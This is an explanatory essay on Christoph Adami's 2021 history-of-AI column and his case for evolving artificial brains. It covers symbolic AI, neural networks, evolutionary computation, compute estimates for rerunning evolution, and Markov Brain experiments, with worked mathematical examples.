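# Christoph Adami's "A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence Research"

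## The essay and the history it reviews, from the 1950s to 2021

"A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence Research" is a seven-page essay by Christoph Adami, a physicist and evolutionary biologist at Michigan State University. It appeared in 2021 in *Artificial Life*, a journal named after its field, the study of life and its processes by building them in software, machines or chemistry. The contents list *Artificial Life, Volume 27* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, places the essay near the end of the Spring 2021 issue, between the research articles and a book review. Although the issue is labeled Spring, its editorial, Dorin and Stepney's *News from the New Co-Editors in Chief* (2021), is dated 2 November.

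The essay was the first instalment of a column. Michigan State University's *Publications* list for Adami's laboratory includes three more: "Making Artificial Brains" (2022), "The Elements of Intelligence" (2023) and "How Brains Perceive the World" (2024). At the start of the 2023 instalment, Adami says the aim of the series is to use Darwinian evolution to produce artificial brains and graft them onto mobile robots, creating "fully embodied sentient machines". Such machines could perceive and feel, and would have bodies through which to sense and act. He offers this as one possible path to general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks and surroundings, including unfamiliar ones. In a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *The Evolutionary Path Towards Sentient Robots*, he had already proposed transplanting evolved brains onto robots that would learn about the world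 by interacting with it.

Adami trained in theoretical physics and moved into biology through computing. He co-created Avida, a program in which small pieces of self-copying code mutate and compete. According to Michigan State University's *Dr. Christoph Adami*, Avida launched the use of such "digital life" to test questions in evolutionary biology. He also wrote a textbook, *Introduction to Artificial Life* (1998). His *Curriculum Vitae* (Adami, 2025) lists more than a decade of teaching in Caltech's program on computation and neural systems, and an associate editorship at the journal *Artificial Life*. He therefore wrote his history of AI as an interested party, since researchers in artificial life had their own ideas about where AI should have gone.

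In this section, Adami's verdicts on that history come from the 2015 talk and the opening of the 2023 column, rather than from the essay itself. The account of events comes mainly from *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

### Symbolic AI

According to an earlier history column in Communications of the ACM, the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in 1955, in the mathematician John McCarthy's proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. The project was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Symbolic AI followed this conjecture literally, using programs that reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols that stand for things in the world.

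The commercial form of the idea was the expert system, a program that held a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Two such rules might read:

- IF the engine will not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
- IF the battery is flat, THEN recommend recharging it.

The program keeps a list of facts, to which a user adds "engine will not turn" and "headlights dim". The program compares the list with the conditions of every rule, finds that both conditions of the battery rule hold, and adds "battery is flat" to the list. On the next pass, the new fact satisfies the recharging rule, and the program displays the advice to recharge the battery. Anyone can trace the advice back through the rules, which is a strength. But a corroded cable produces the same two symptoms, and the program will keep recommending a recharge until somebody thinks to write a rule for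 corroded cables.

This trouble was acute in language. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, recalls two sentences from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The words line up but the grammar differs, and a reader can tell only by knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. On the symbolic view, a machine that parses English needs vast background knowledge, and efforts to write that knowledge down failed. A group at IBM got further in the 1970s and 1980s by not trying to write it down. They fitted a model of how likely one English word is to follow another, using 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took all night to transcribe one sentence.

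Expert systems went from boom to bust. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell to its lowest point around 1999. People in the field call this period the AI winter. Companies kept using rule-based programs and renamed them "business logic".

Adami is harsher about this era's results in the 2015 talk than about its ideas in the 2023 column. In the talk he says that engineers had tried for over fifty years to match human intelligence, "with only limited success in some specialized arenas such as chess". In the column he describes his own account of intelligence as closely aligned with the "knowledge-level" theories of the late twentieth century, which Allen Newell and John Anderson developed to explain thinking as the use of stored knowledge. He faults these theorists for never trying to measure the knowledge as information.

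He thinks the omission allowed a famous objection from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that strings of symbols have no meaning by themselves, whereas thoughts are about things. Adami replies that information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, quantifies the link between a symbol and what it stands for. In the car example, suppose that half of the cars that come in have flat batteries. Before looking at the program's entry for the battery, a mechanic has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the entry always matches the battery, reading it removes the whole bit. If the entry is random, reading it removes no uncertainty, so the symbol "battery is flat" carries no information about the battery.

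It is doubtful that this refutes Searle, because the mercury in a thermometer also shares information with the room, and few people would say it has thoughts about the temperature. But Adami's approach does give experimenters a number they can compute for a machine's internal states, which theories of meaning seldom provide.

His complaint also fits the cognitive theorists better than AI as a whole. By 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published a way of reasoning with networks of beliefs in which each belief has a probability that changes as evidence arrives. Haigh, in his history in Communications of the ACM, treats this as the turning point after which leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps switched to probabilistic methods. Pearl's networks measure degrees of belief, not the information a symbol shares with the world, but that information is easy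 to calculate from the probabilities.

### Neural networks, from the perceptron to 2021

Connectionism, which is as old as symbolic AI, tries to build intelligence from networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used US military funding to build the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs.

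A single perceptron unit does very little. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Training is just as plain. After a wrong answer, each weight changes according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input on that connection, $t$ the correct answer, $y$ the unit's answer and $\eta$ a small step size. If the unit answered 0 and should have answered 1, the weights on the active inputs go up a little. Nobody writes a rule at any point.

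The trouble is what such a unit cannot do however long the training lasts. The standard example is exclusive-or, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so $0 \le \theta$;
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so $w_1 > \theta$;
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so $w_2 > \theta$;
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$.

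Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work. (Geometrically, the unit draws one straight line across a square, and no straight line separates one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other.)

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of one-layer perceptrons in a 1969 book. By the 1980s, Haigh found, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. An extra layer removes the obstacle. A network can compute exclusive-or if one hidden unit computes "at least one input is on", another computes "both inputs are on", and an output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. But researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden units. When the output is wrong, the training rule above can be used to correct the weights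 that feed the output, but there is no correct answer $t$ for a hidden unit.

Backpropagation supplies the missing step. It is the method that works out how each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that it can be adjusted. It needs units whose output changes gradually, because the all-or-nothing perceptron gives no hint that a slightly larger weight would have been slightly better. Take the smallest possible case, one input $x$, one hidden unit $h$ and one output $y$:

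$$h = \max(0,\, w_1 x), \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2.$$

Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$, and let the correct answer be $t = 2$. Then $h = 0.5$, $y = 1$, and the error $E$ is 0.5. The calculation now runs backwards from the error, which changes with the output at the rate $y - t = -1$. The output changes with $w_2$ in proportion to $h$, so the error changes with $w_2$ at the rate $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The output changes with the hidden unit in proportion to $w_2$, so the error changes with the hidden unit at the rate $-1 \times 2 = -2$. Because $x = 1$, the rate for $w_1$ is also $-2$. Both weights have negative rates, so a small increase in either one lowers the error, and a change in $w_1$ has four times the effect of the same change in $w_2$. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate gives $w_1 = 0.7$ and $w_2 = 2.05$. The output rises to 1.435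 and the error falls to about 0.16. The arithmetic is the same in a large network, where one backward sweep gives the rate for every weight.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. The first high-profile success came from Bell Labs, whose researchers trained networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. From 1996 their system read checks in commercial machines. But neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s because researchers lacked data and computing power as much as ideas.

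Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, usually on large amounts of data. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech-recognition system that had taken the company over a decade to build. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. It ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computation, and easily beat programs whose specialized algorithms had been refined for years. Investment in the field then rose sharply. By the time of Adami's essay, the deep-learning system AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players (2016), and another, GPT-3 (2020), could write passable prose on almost any subject.

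Adami's remark about chess looks out of touch given these dates. He made it three years after AlexNet, when networks were already transcribing speech on ordinary phones. He was probably holding machines to a stricter standard than success at any one task, since in the same talk he speaks of intelligence "that rivals human performance" and proposes biological evolution as the way to reach it after past failures.

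Adami did not object to neural networks themselves. The brains he wants to evolve are networks, including a kind that his group calls Markov Brains. He describes the 2022 column as a discussion of the components, topology (which units connect to which) and optimization methods of artificial neural networks. Optimization is the search for good settings, and backpropagation has at least one competing method.

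### Evolutionary algorithms and artificial life

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that copies, mutates and selects candidate solutions over many generations. John Holland of the University of Michigan created the best-known variety, genetic algorithms, in the 1960s, according to Space Daily's *Can Sentient Machines Evolve* (2003).

An evolutionary algorithm can train the exclusive-or network described earlier. With two hidden units and one output unit, the network has six weights and three thresholds, so nine numbers describe it completely. The algorithm starts with, for example, a hundred lists of nine random numbers. It builds the network that each list describes, runs it on the four possible pairs of inputs, and counts the right answers. This count, from 0 to 4, is the fitness function, which determines which lists are copied. The algorithm discards the low scorers, copies the high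 scorers, and changes a few numbers at random in the copies. Many versions also splice two parents together. The algorithm then scores the new lists and repeats the process until one scores 4. Researchers call the use of an evolutionary algorithm on a neural network neuroevolution, and it can change the wiring as well as the weights.

The procedure doesn't need to identify which weight caused an error, so it can train networks of all-or-nothing units, which backpropagation can't, and it works on tasks where the only feedback is whether a robot reached the door. But it is inefficient, because a score of 3 out of 4 doesn't show which of the nine numbers to change. The algorithm has to try many changes blindly, whereas backpropagation computes which way to change all of them in one pass. This inefficiency hardly matters with nine numbers but matters a great deal with billions.

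Haigh is unimpressed by the biological vocabulary and thinks it describes hill climbing, the old technique of making small changes and keeping those that help. That is a fair description of the example above. It fits less well when nobody specifies a score, which was the case that interested artificial life researchers.

That field goes back to a lecture in the late 1940s in which John von Neumann proposed treating natural organisms as automata, machines that act on their surroundings and their own internal state. *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man-made life* traces the field from that lecture to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on or off according to its neighbors, and then to Christopher Langton, who reduced the number of possible cell states in von Neumann's automaton from 29 to 8. Langton brought the scattered work together at a workshop in 1987. He defined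 the field's subject as "life as it could be", in contrast to the life that biologists find on Earth, as Dorin and Stepney write in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (2024).

In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer populated by programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors. Programs left descendants by competing successfully for processor time and memory, not by scoring well on a fitness function that Ray chose. Ray reported evolutionary dynamics like those of biological populations, only much faster. Avida is the same kind of system.

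In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark counted artificial life, along with symbolic AI and connectionism, as one of the three main approaches to AI. He defined it broadly, to include genetic algorithms and embodied intelligence, the program of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had grown tired of robots that built a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then tried to follow it. He argued that insects move fluidly with tiny brains, and that robots should likewise get their intelligence from constant interaction with their surroundings. Adami's proposal to put evolved brains on mobile robots fits Clark's definition of artificial life.

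Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that artificial life "fizzled as a meta discipline", as cybernetics had decades before, while the simulation of biological processes continued under the name of systems biology. Adami takes the opposite view in his column, that evolution could still lead to general intelligence and may be the best route to it. Harvey (2024) divides the technical work of AI into a symbolic camp and one inspired by cybernetics or artificial life, and credits the second with making deep learning possible.

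These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Haigh criticizes artificial life as an umbrella science that would unite biology, robotics and AI, and it did fail to become that. It survived as a specialty. Its journal reached its thirtieth volume in 2024, and Scientific American found its practitioners still fending off questions about what the work was for. Harvey can count deep learning as a success for the second camp only because he puts both neural networks and artificial life in it. The two do share ancestry, but AlexNet was trained with backpropagation, whose success is little evidence for evolutionary search and, if anything, removed one motive for trying it.

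Adami was also going against the habits of his own field. Artificial life researchers had traditionally avoided high-level intelligence, partly because they had seen AI research fail embarrassingly there and partly because they preferred order that emerges from many simple parts to a brain that directs everything. In the Space Daily article, Holland thought computer sentience was possible but still far off.

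Still, in 2021 plenty of people doubted that deep learning alone would reach general intelligence. Toosi, Bottino and colleagues (2021) subtitled their survey, *A Brief History of AI*, "How to Prevent Another Winter". At a workshop that July, described in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), biologists and computer scientists looked for features of natural evolution that existing algorithms lacked. Brooks opened the workshop by asking whether computation blinds researchers to the essentials of evolution. A few months after Adami's essay, Solé and Seoane, in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, judged that human-like intelligence was far off and that larger multilayered networks would not be enough to reach it. They complained that AI researchers used evolutionary algorithms but "too often ignored" evolutionary arguments.

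## The case for evolving intelligence instead of designing it

Adami's case for evolution begins with a claim about why earlier AI fell short. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. To design a mind, engineers need to know how minds work.
2. They do not know.
3. Evolution can build a working brain without anyone knowing how the brain works.
4. Evolution has built intelligent brains at least once, on Earth.
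5. So people can run evolution in a computer and get intelligence again.

Adami has argued along these lines for about a decade. In the abstract of his 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, he promised to explain the "central reason" for AI's failure and how evolution overcomes it. In the society's press release for the same meeting, *Evolving robot brains* (2015), he said earlier attempts failed because "we don't understand how our own brains work". He added that we do know how evolution works and can speed it up inside a computer. He later described the 2021 essay's part in the column simply as reviewing the history of AI research.

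Adami gives the fullest version of the argument in a blog post, *What gets your attention?* (14 October 2024). He writes of artificial intelligence that "We can make it alright, but we can't design it", and proposes using evolution, which has already produced intelligence at least once. He also says that nobody has yet succeeded in making AI. He wrote this two years after ChatGPT came out, but by AI he means artificial brains that behave just like human ones.

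Arend Hintze, who evolves digital brains and has written many papers with Adami, reached the same conclusion from a different premise. He wrote *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (Hintze, 2016) in response to the news that a program had beaten a top Go player. He wanted a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, but admitted that this goal is fuzzy. "We can't engineer what we can't define", he wrote. He also saw no point in waiting for neuroscience, because he did not expect it ever to produce a simple algorithm that explains the brain.

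Hintze's premise is a problem for evolution too. An evolutionary algorithm needs a fitness function, and Adami's laboratory uses success at a task someone has chosen, such as finding the exit of a maze. The experimenter doesn't have to work out how a brain should do the task, but still has to specify the task. The same is true of training a neural network, and this has become a serious objection to Adami's argument since 2021. His argument therefore depends heavily on what he thinks intelligence is for.

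### Intelligence as the reduction of uncertainty

In his 2023 column, Adami doubts that anyone will ever find a unique, universal definition of intelligence. He treats it as an evolutionary response to uncertain environments, the trait that lets an organism reduce its uncertainty about the world and use what it learns to beat competitors, cooperate with allies and get resources without coming to harm. Intelligence raises fitness because organisms that do this well leave more offspring.

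Uncertainty here has Shannon's meaning. If an organism may encounter any of $n$ kinds of thing, and meets kind $i$ with probability $p(x_i)$, its uncertainty in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,\log_2 p(x_i).$$

In the blog post, Adami uses the example of someone who reaches the car and finds no key in the usual pocket. People then try the other pocket, then the desk, then the counter, rather than searching at random, because experience has given them a model of where keys tend to be.

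Suppose the thing being searched for could be in any of eight places. To a person with no experience, all eight are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits and the search takes 4.5 tries on average. Suppose experience gives the most likely place a chance of 1/2, the next three 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each of the other four 1/64. The uncertainty falls to 2 bits, and searching in order of likelihood takes about two tries on average. An animal that searches for food this way saves time and energy.

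Adami names five elements of intelligence and confines them to what happens inside the brain. He takes sensors and motors as given.

- Categorization sorts what the senses deliver into kinds. How fine the sorting should be depends on its use: the difference between a chair and a stool matters in some situations and not in others. Some categories are innate, like the fear of red in certain birds.
- Memory keeps information about the past available.
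- Prediction uses present and past information to anticipate what comes next.
- Learning changes behavior with experience. Adami models it as a rule that makes a response more likely after it succeeds and less likely after it fails.
- Representation is a model of the world inside the brain, which the brain can use when the senses show nothing relevant. His group has a way of measuring it.

Adami concedes that the number five is somewhat arbitrary and that the elements overlap. Each can be described in terms of information and so, at least in principle, measured in an evolved brain. By this standard a bacterium that swims toward sugar has a little intelligence, but the definition doesn't explain how intelligence could get from that level to a physicist's. Adami relies on the environment to explain that progress, since harder environments should favor better brains.

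Adami considers other brains the hardest part of the environment. In the press release he says the best path toward self-aware intelligence is to evolve robots in complicated worlds that force them to interact. When robots have to model each other's brains, "they are thinking about thinking", and he believes this is the onset of consciousness. This fits his definition. A robot can predict a falling rock from its position and speed, but a rival's next move depends on what the rival knows and wants, which sensors can't detect. To reduce that uncertainty, the robot needs a model of the rival's brain. If the rival is also modeling the robot, that model has to include the rival's picture of the robot.

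Adami's example is less convincing than his idea. The robots had to leave a room in an order they settled among themselves, then return in the same order or in reverse, so they had to tell each other apart. After evolving, they seemed to do this by signaling their roles with certain motions. But a robot can react to a signal without modeling the sender's mind, much as a driver can respond to a turn signal without considering the other driver's thoughts. Even a robot that did model other minds might have no experiences at all. Adami presents the link to consciousness as a belief, and it needs its own argument.

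### AI-generating algorithms

A computer scientist with a background in neuroevolution made a related proposal two years before Adami's essay. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described what he called the manual approach to AI. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and at some point somebody has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. He thought this might succeed but would be extraordinarily difficult. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple process that starts from scratch and learns everything needed for general intelligence. It has three pillars:

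- a search for network architectures, meaning how the units connect;
- a search for the learning algorithms themselves, so that the system learns how to learn;
- the automatic generation of environments in which to learn.

Clune relies on Adami's main evidence, that Darwinian evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", nonetheless produced the human mind. In Clune's view, this makes evolution the only approach we can be certain works. He also argues from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, hand-written programs gave way to hand-made feature detectors combined with learning, and then to fully learned networks such as AlexNet, with better results each time. He expected the same to happen to the machinery of learning.

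Adami wants to evolve brains, whereas Clune says that the outer search, which produces the learners, does not require evolution and can use methods based on gradients (the rates of change that backpropagation computes) instead. Unlike Adami, Clune does not call for robot bodies. His objection to design is also more practical than Adami's, since it concerns the labor of finding and assembling parts more than our ignorance of the brain.

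Clune also addresses what to select for, which Hintze's argument left open. He thinks selecting directly for general intelligence would fail even if somebody could measure it. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so there would be no differences to select between. In other cases, changes that raise the score in the short term lead to a dead end. Letting agents compete forever in one fixed world wouldn't help either, because no amount of virtual soccer will produce an agent that writes poetry.

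Clune therefore wanted to generate the environments as well. In POET, a program he built with colleagues, a simulated robot learns to cross an easy obstacle course. Once it does well enough, the program copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap. It discards new courses that are too easy, or too hard for every robot, and starts each remaining one with a copy of the robot that does best on it. A robot that has settled into a poor way of crossing one course is sometimes replaced by a better robot from another. Clune hoped that a much richer version would keep inventing challenges until general intelligence evolved as the solution to some of them, as it did on Earth. POET itself could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps. He considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three pillars. If he is right, the mazes and catching games of Adami's laboratory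 lack the most important ingredient, the generation of new environments.

### The observer-selection objection

Adami and Clune both argue from the fact that evolution has produced intelligence before. This shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that was, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. If intelligence evolved on most planets with life, we would find that it had evolved on ours. We would find the same if it took so much luck that it evolved on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$, because everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded.

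Whether this objection works depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. The objection then fails almost immediately, because up to $10^{1000}$ times as many such observers would exist if intelligence were easy to evolve. But the principle favors easy evolution almost regardless of the evidence. Even if everything biologists knew favored the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the principle should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the principle.

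The rival principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption, has people reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers that exist. Under this assumption, the mere fact that humans evolved gives no information about how likely intelligence is to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect does not bias.

Some of the evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait. Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they won't necessarily find it in other lineages, such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants separately evolved similarly capable brains. This is decent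 evidence that going from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain doesn't take extraordinary luck. It doesn't show whether luck was needed for steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of neurons, or for the stretch from a crow's intelligence to a human's, which only one lineage has covered.

Timing provides a further clue. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through $n$ hard steps in time $t$ grows as $t^n$, so among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that have succeeded by time $t$ is

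$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so humans arrived with four fifths of the period gone. With seven hard steps, 21% of planets where intelligence evolves would produce it as early as Earth did or earlier, a figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson. With twenty steps it would be about 1%, and with a hundred, two in ten billion. So there were probably few hard steps, and the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and any one of them could have been extremely improbable.

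The timing of our appearance is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should have expected to appear early. We appeared late, which suggests to him that intelligence never evolves on most planets like ours.

I don't think the objection is fatal to Adami's argument, and neither do Shulman and Bostrom, who conclude that the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. Adami also starts with artificial neurons, whereas natural evolution had to produce cells and nerves first. If the very improbable step was the first cell or the first nerve, he doesn't have to repeat it.

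### The cost of rerunning evolution

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, it was enormous. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to match what went on in the brains of all our ancestors since the first neurons. She measured it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. She supposed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does the equivalent of roughly $10^4$ FLOP per second, and that about $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they performed $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. Nervous systems have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds, so the total is

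$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Evolution used about 200 trillion times as much. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in a little over twenty years, but sustaining that growth is a lot to assume when the largest known data center already represents some $35 billion in capital costs. Newer models also don't always use more computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, though a reply notes that the largest may have exceeded that.

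Cotra's figure is rough, and other reasonable assumptions raise it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that $10^{25}$ neurons are alive at a time. Simulating each with a very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and simulating a billion years in one year requires running a billion times faster than real time, so the computer would need to perform $10^{37}$ FLOP per second. The total for the year is about $3 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP, roughly three thousand times Cotra's. Their estimates of the required speed range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is.

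These calculations cover only brains. Natural selection could test them in a physical world that already existed, while a programmer has to simulate one or build robots. Shulman and Bostrom warn that evolving robots in the real world, in real time, might take millions of years to repeat the important developments. Adami's group avoids this by evolving brains in simulation and downloading the survivors into robots, but the brains can adapt only to what the simulation contains.

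The natural reply is that nobody needs to repeat natural history. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. It often selected against intelligence, because big brains burn energy and take time to mature. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. Someone evolving artificial brains can skip all this and set a series of gradually harder tests. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can still be struck by lightning.

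Shulman and Bostrom say that nobody knows whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It would have to save a little over 14 to fit Cotra's total into a training run the size of Grok 4's. Cotra does make one encouraging comparison, with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, less than evolution used in a second, and it is much more capable than the first animals with neurons. But AlphaStar learned largely through backpropagation, so its success is evidence that a different method can work with less computation than evolution used, which is little help to someone who proposes to use evolution.

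Directed selection reduces the computation needed, but it also weakens Adami's argument. To choose tests that lead step by step toward general intelligence, a breeder needs some idea of what the steps are. Evolution on Earth didn't require that knowledge, but it had $10^{41}$ FLOP available.

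## How Adami's group evolves artificial brains, and what the experiments found

Adami's laboratory uses artificial brains with about 16 neurons in its main experiments, and a computer can simulate the whole life of one in a moment. Brains this small can't do much, but researchers can record every neuron at every step, which nobody can do with an animal.

### How a Markov Brain works

The group usually uses the Markov Brain, a network of neurons that are either on (1) or off (0) and are joined by logic gates that a genome specifies. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. The world sets the values of the sensor neurons. The values of the motor neurons determine what the agent (the simulated creature that the brain controls) does next. The remaining neurons are hidden. Each gate reads a few neurons, looks up their values in a table and writes the result to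 one or more neurons.

Here is a brain with four neurons and two gates:

- Neurons 1 and 2 are the left and right sensors, neuron 3 is hidden, and neuron 4 is a motor that moves the agent to the right.
- Gate A copies neuron 1 to neuron 3.
- Gate B reads neurons 2 and 3. It writes 1 to neuron 4 if both are on, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an object passes over the agent from left to right. It starts over the left sensor, so the four neurons read 1, 0, 0, 0. Gate A writes 1 to neuron 3, and gate B writes 0 to neuron 4. The object then moves over the right sensor, the world overwrites the sensors, and the neurons read 0, 1, 1, 0. The next update goes like this:

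| Gate | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | neuron 1 = 0 | neuron 3 = 0 |
| B | neuron 2 = 1, neuron 3 = 1 | neuron 4 = 1 |

The motor comes on and the agent follows the object. An object moving the other way never turns the motor on, because neuron 3 is still off when the object is over the right sensor. So these two gates make a motion detector. It works only because every gate reads the old values before any gate writes. If gate A wrote first in the second update, it would erase neuron 3 before gate B could read it.

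The next state of a Markov Brain depends only on its current state, but the brain can still remember things for a long time. As *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) explains, a neuron can keep a value by repeatedly writing to itself. Suppose a third gate copied neuron 3 back to itself. Two gates would then write to neuron 3, and in the older versions of the Markov Brain a neuron comes on if any gate writes 1 to it. Neuron 3 would come on the first time anything crossed the left sensor, and then stay on.

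The genome is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, most of which code for nothing. In the original version, 42 followed by 213 marks the start of a gene (the 42 is a tribute to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*). The numbers after that specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which neurons it reads and writes, and its table. Gate B's gene would encode "two inputs, one output, read 2 and 3, write 4", followed by the table for AND.

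The settings in Marstaller, Hintze and Adami's *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) are typical. They started with genomes of 5,000 random numbers and planted four start markers in each, because the marker occurs by chance in only one of 65,536 pairs of numbers. In every generation, the program built 100 brains from 100 genomes, scored them on a task, and copied genomes with a probability proportional to fitness. Each number in a copy had a 0.5% chance of changing at random, or about 25 changes in a genome of the starting length. Sometimes the program also deleted a stretch of a few hundred numbers, or duplicated one and inserted the copy elsewhere. Changing a single number can rewire a gate or alter its logic. A duplication can give the brain a spare gate, which later mutations can modify while the original keeps working.

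### Measuring what a brain knows

Marstaller and colleagues also wanted to measure how much a brain knows about its world beyond what its sensors show at that moment. They call this quantity representation, or $R$. For a world $W$, a brain's internal neurons $B$ and its sensors $S$,

$$R = I(W;B\mid S) = H(W\mid S) - H(W\mid B,S).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the world that remains when the states of the sensors are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the states of the internal neurons are known as well, and $R$ is the difference between the two terms in bits.

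The motion detector gives a case where $R$ is 1. Suppose an object is over the right sensor, and it is equally likely to have come from the left or to have just arrived from the right. The sensors read 0, 1 either way, so they leave one bit of uncertainty about the direction. Neuron 3 is on if the object came from the left and off if it didn't, which removes the whole bit:

$$R = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

Now take a brain with one sensor, which shows whether a lamp is on, and one internal neuron that copies the sensor. The neuron matches the lamp perfectly, so the two share one bit of information. But the sensor has already removed all the uncertainty about the lamp, and the neuron has nothing left to remove:

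$$R = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

This solves part of the problem that thermometers pose for Adami's reply to Searle, since an instrument that only passes on its current reading scores zero. Marstaller and colleagues make the same point about a digital camera. But a camera that still holds a photo of a room after the lights go off is a harder case. Its $R$ is above zero because the photo gives information about the furniture that the dark sensor doesn't. Marstaller and colleagues want representation to serve the system's goals, but the formula doesn't include goals, so they had to check separately whether brains with more $R$ did better at something.

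### Catching blocks

The task they chose takes place on a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high. The agent sits on the bottom row while a block falls toward it diagonally. It should catch small blocks, which are two squares wide, and avoid large ones, which are four. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-square gap in the middle, so five of the eight patterns it can see don't reveal the block's size. The agent has to compare what it sees at different moments to work out the block's size and direction, then move to catch or avoid it. Each brain faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction.

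After 10,000 generations, 18 of 200 populations had produced a Markov Brain that made all 80 decisions correctly. The researchers also evolved 200 populations of more conventional neural networks, whose wiring could change too. None of these got all 80 right, but the best got 77 and the networks were still improving. Fitness and $R$ had a correlation of 0.55 among the Markov Brains, but no significant correlation among the conventional networks. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that the conventional networks had trouble forming memories at all. If so, how well $R$ predicts success depends on the type of brain, although they hoped the measure would apply to any cognitive system.

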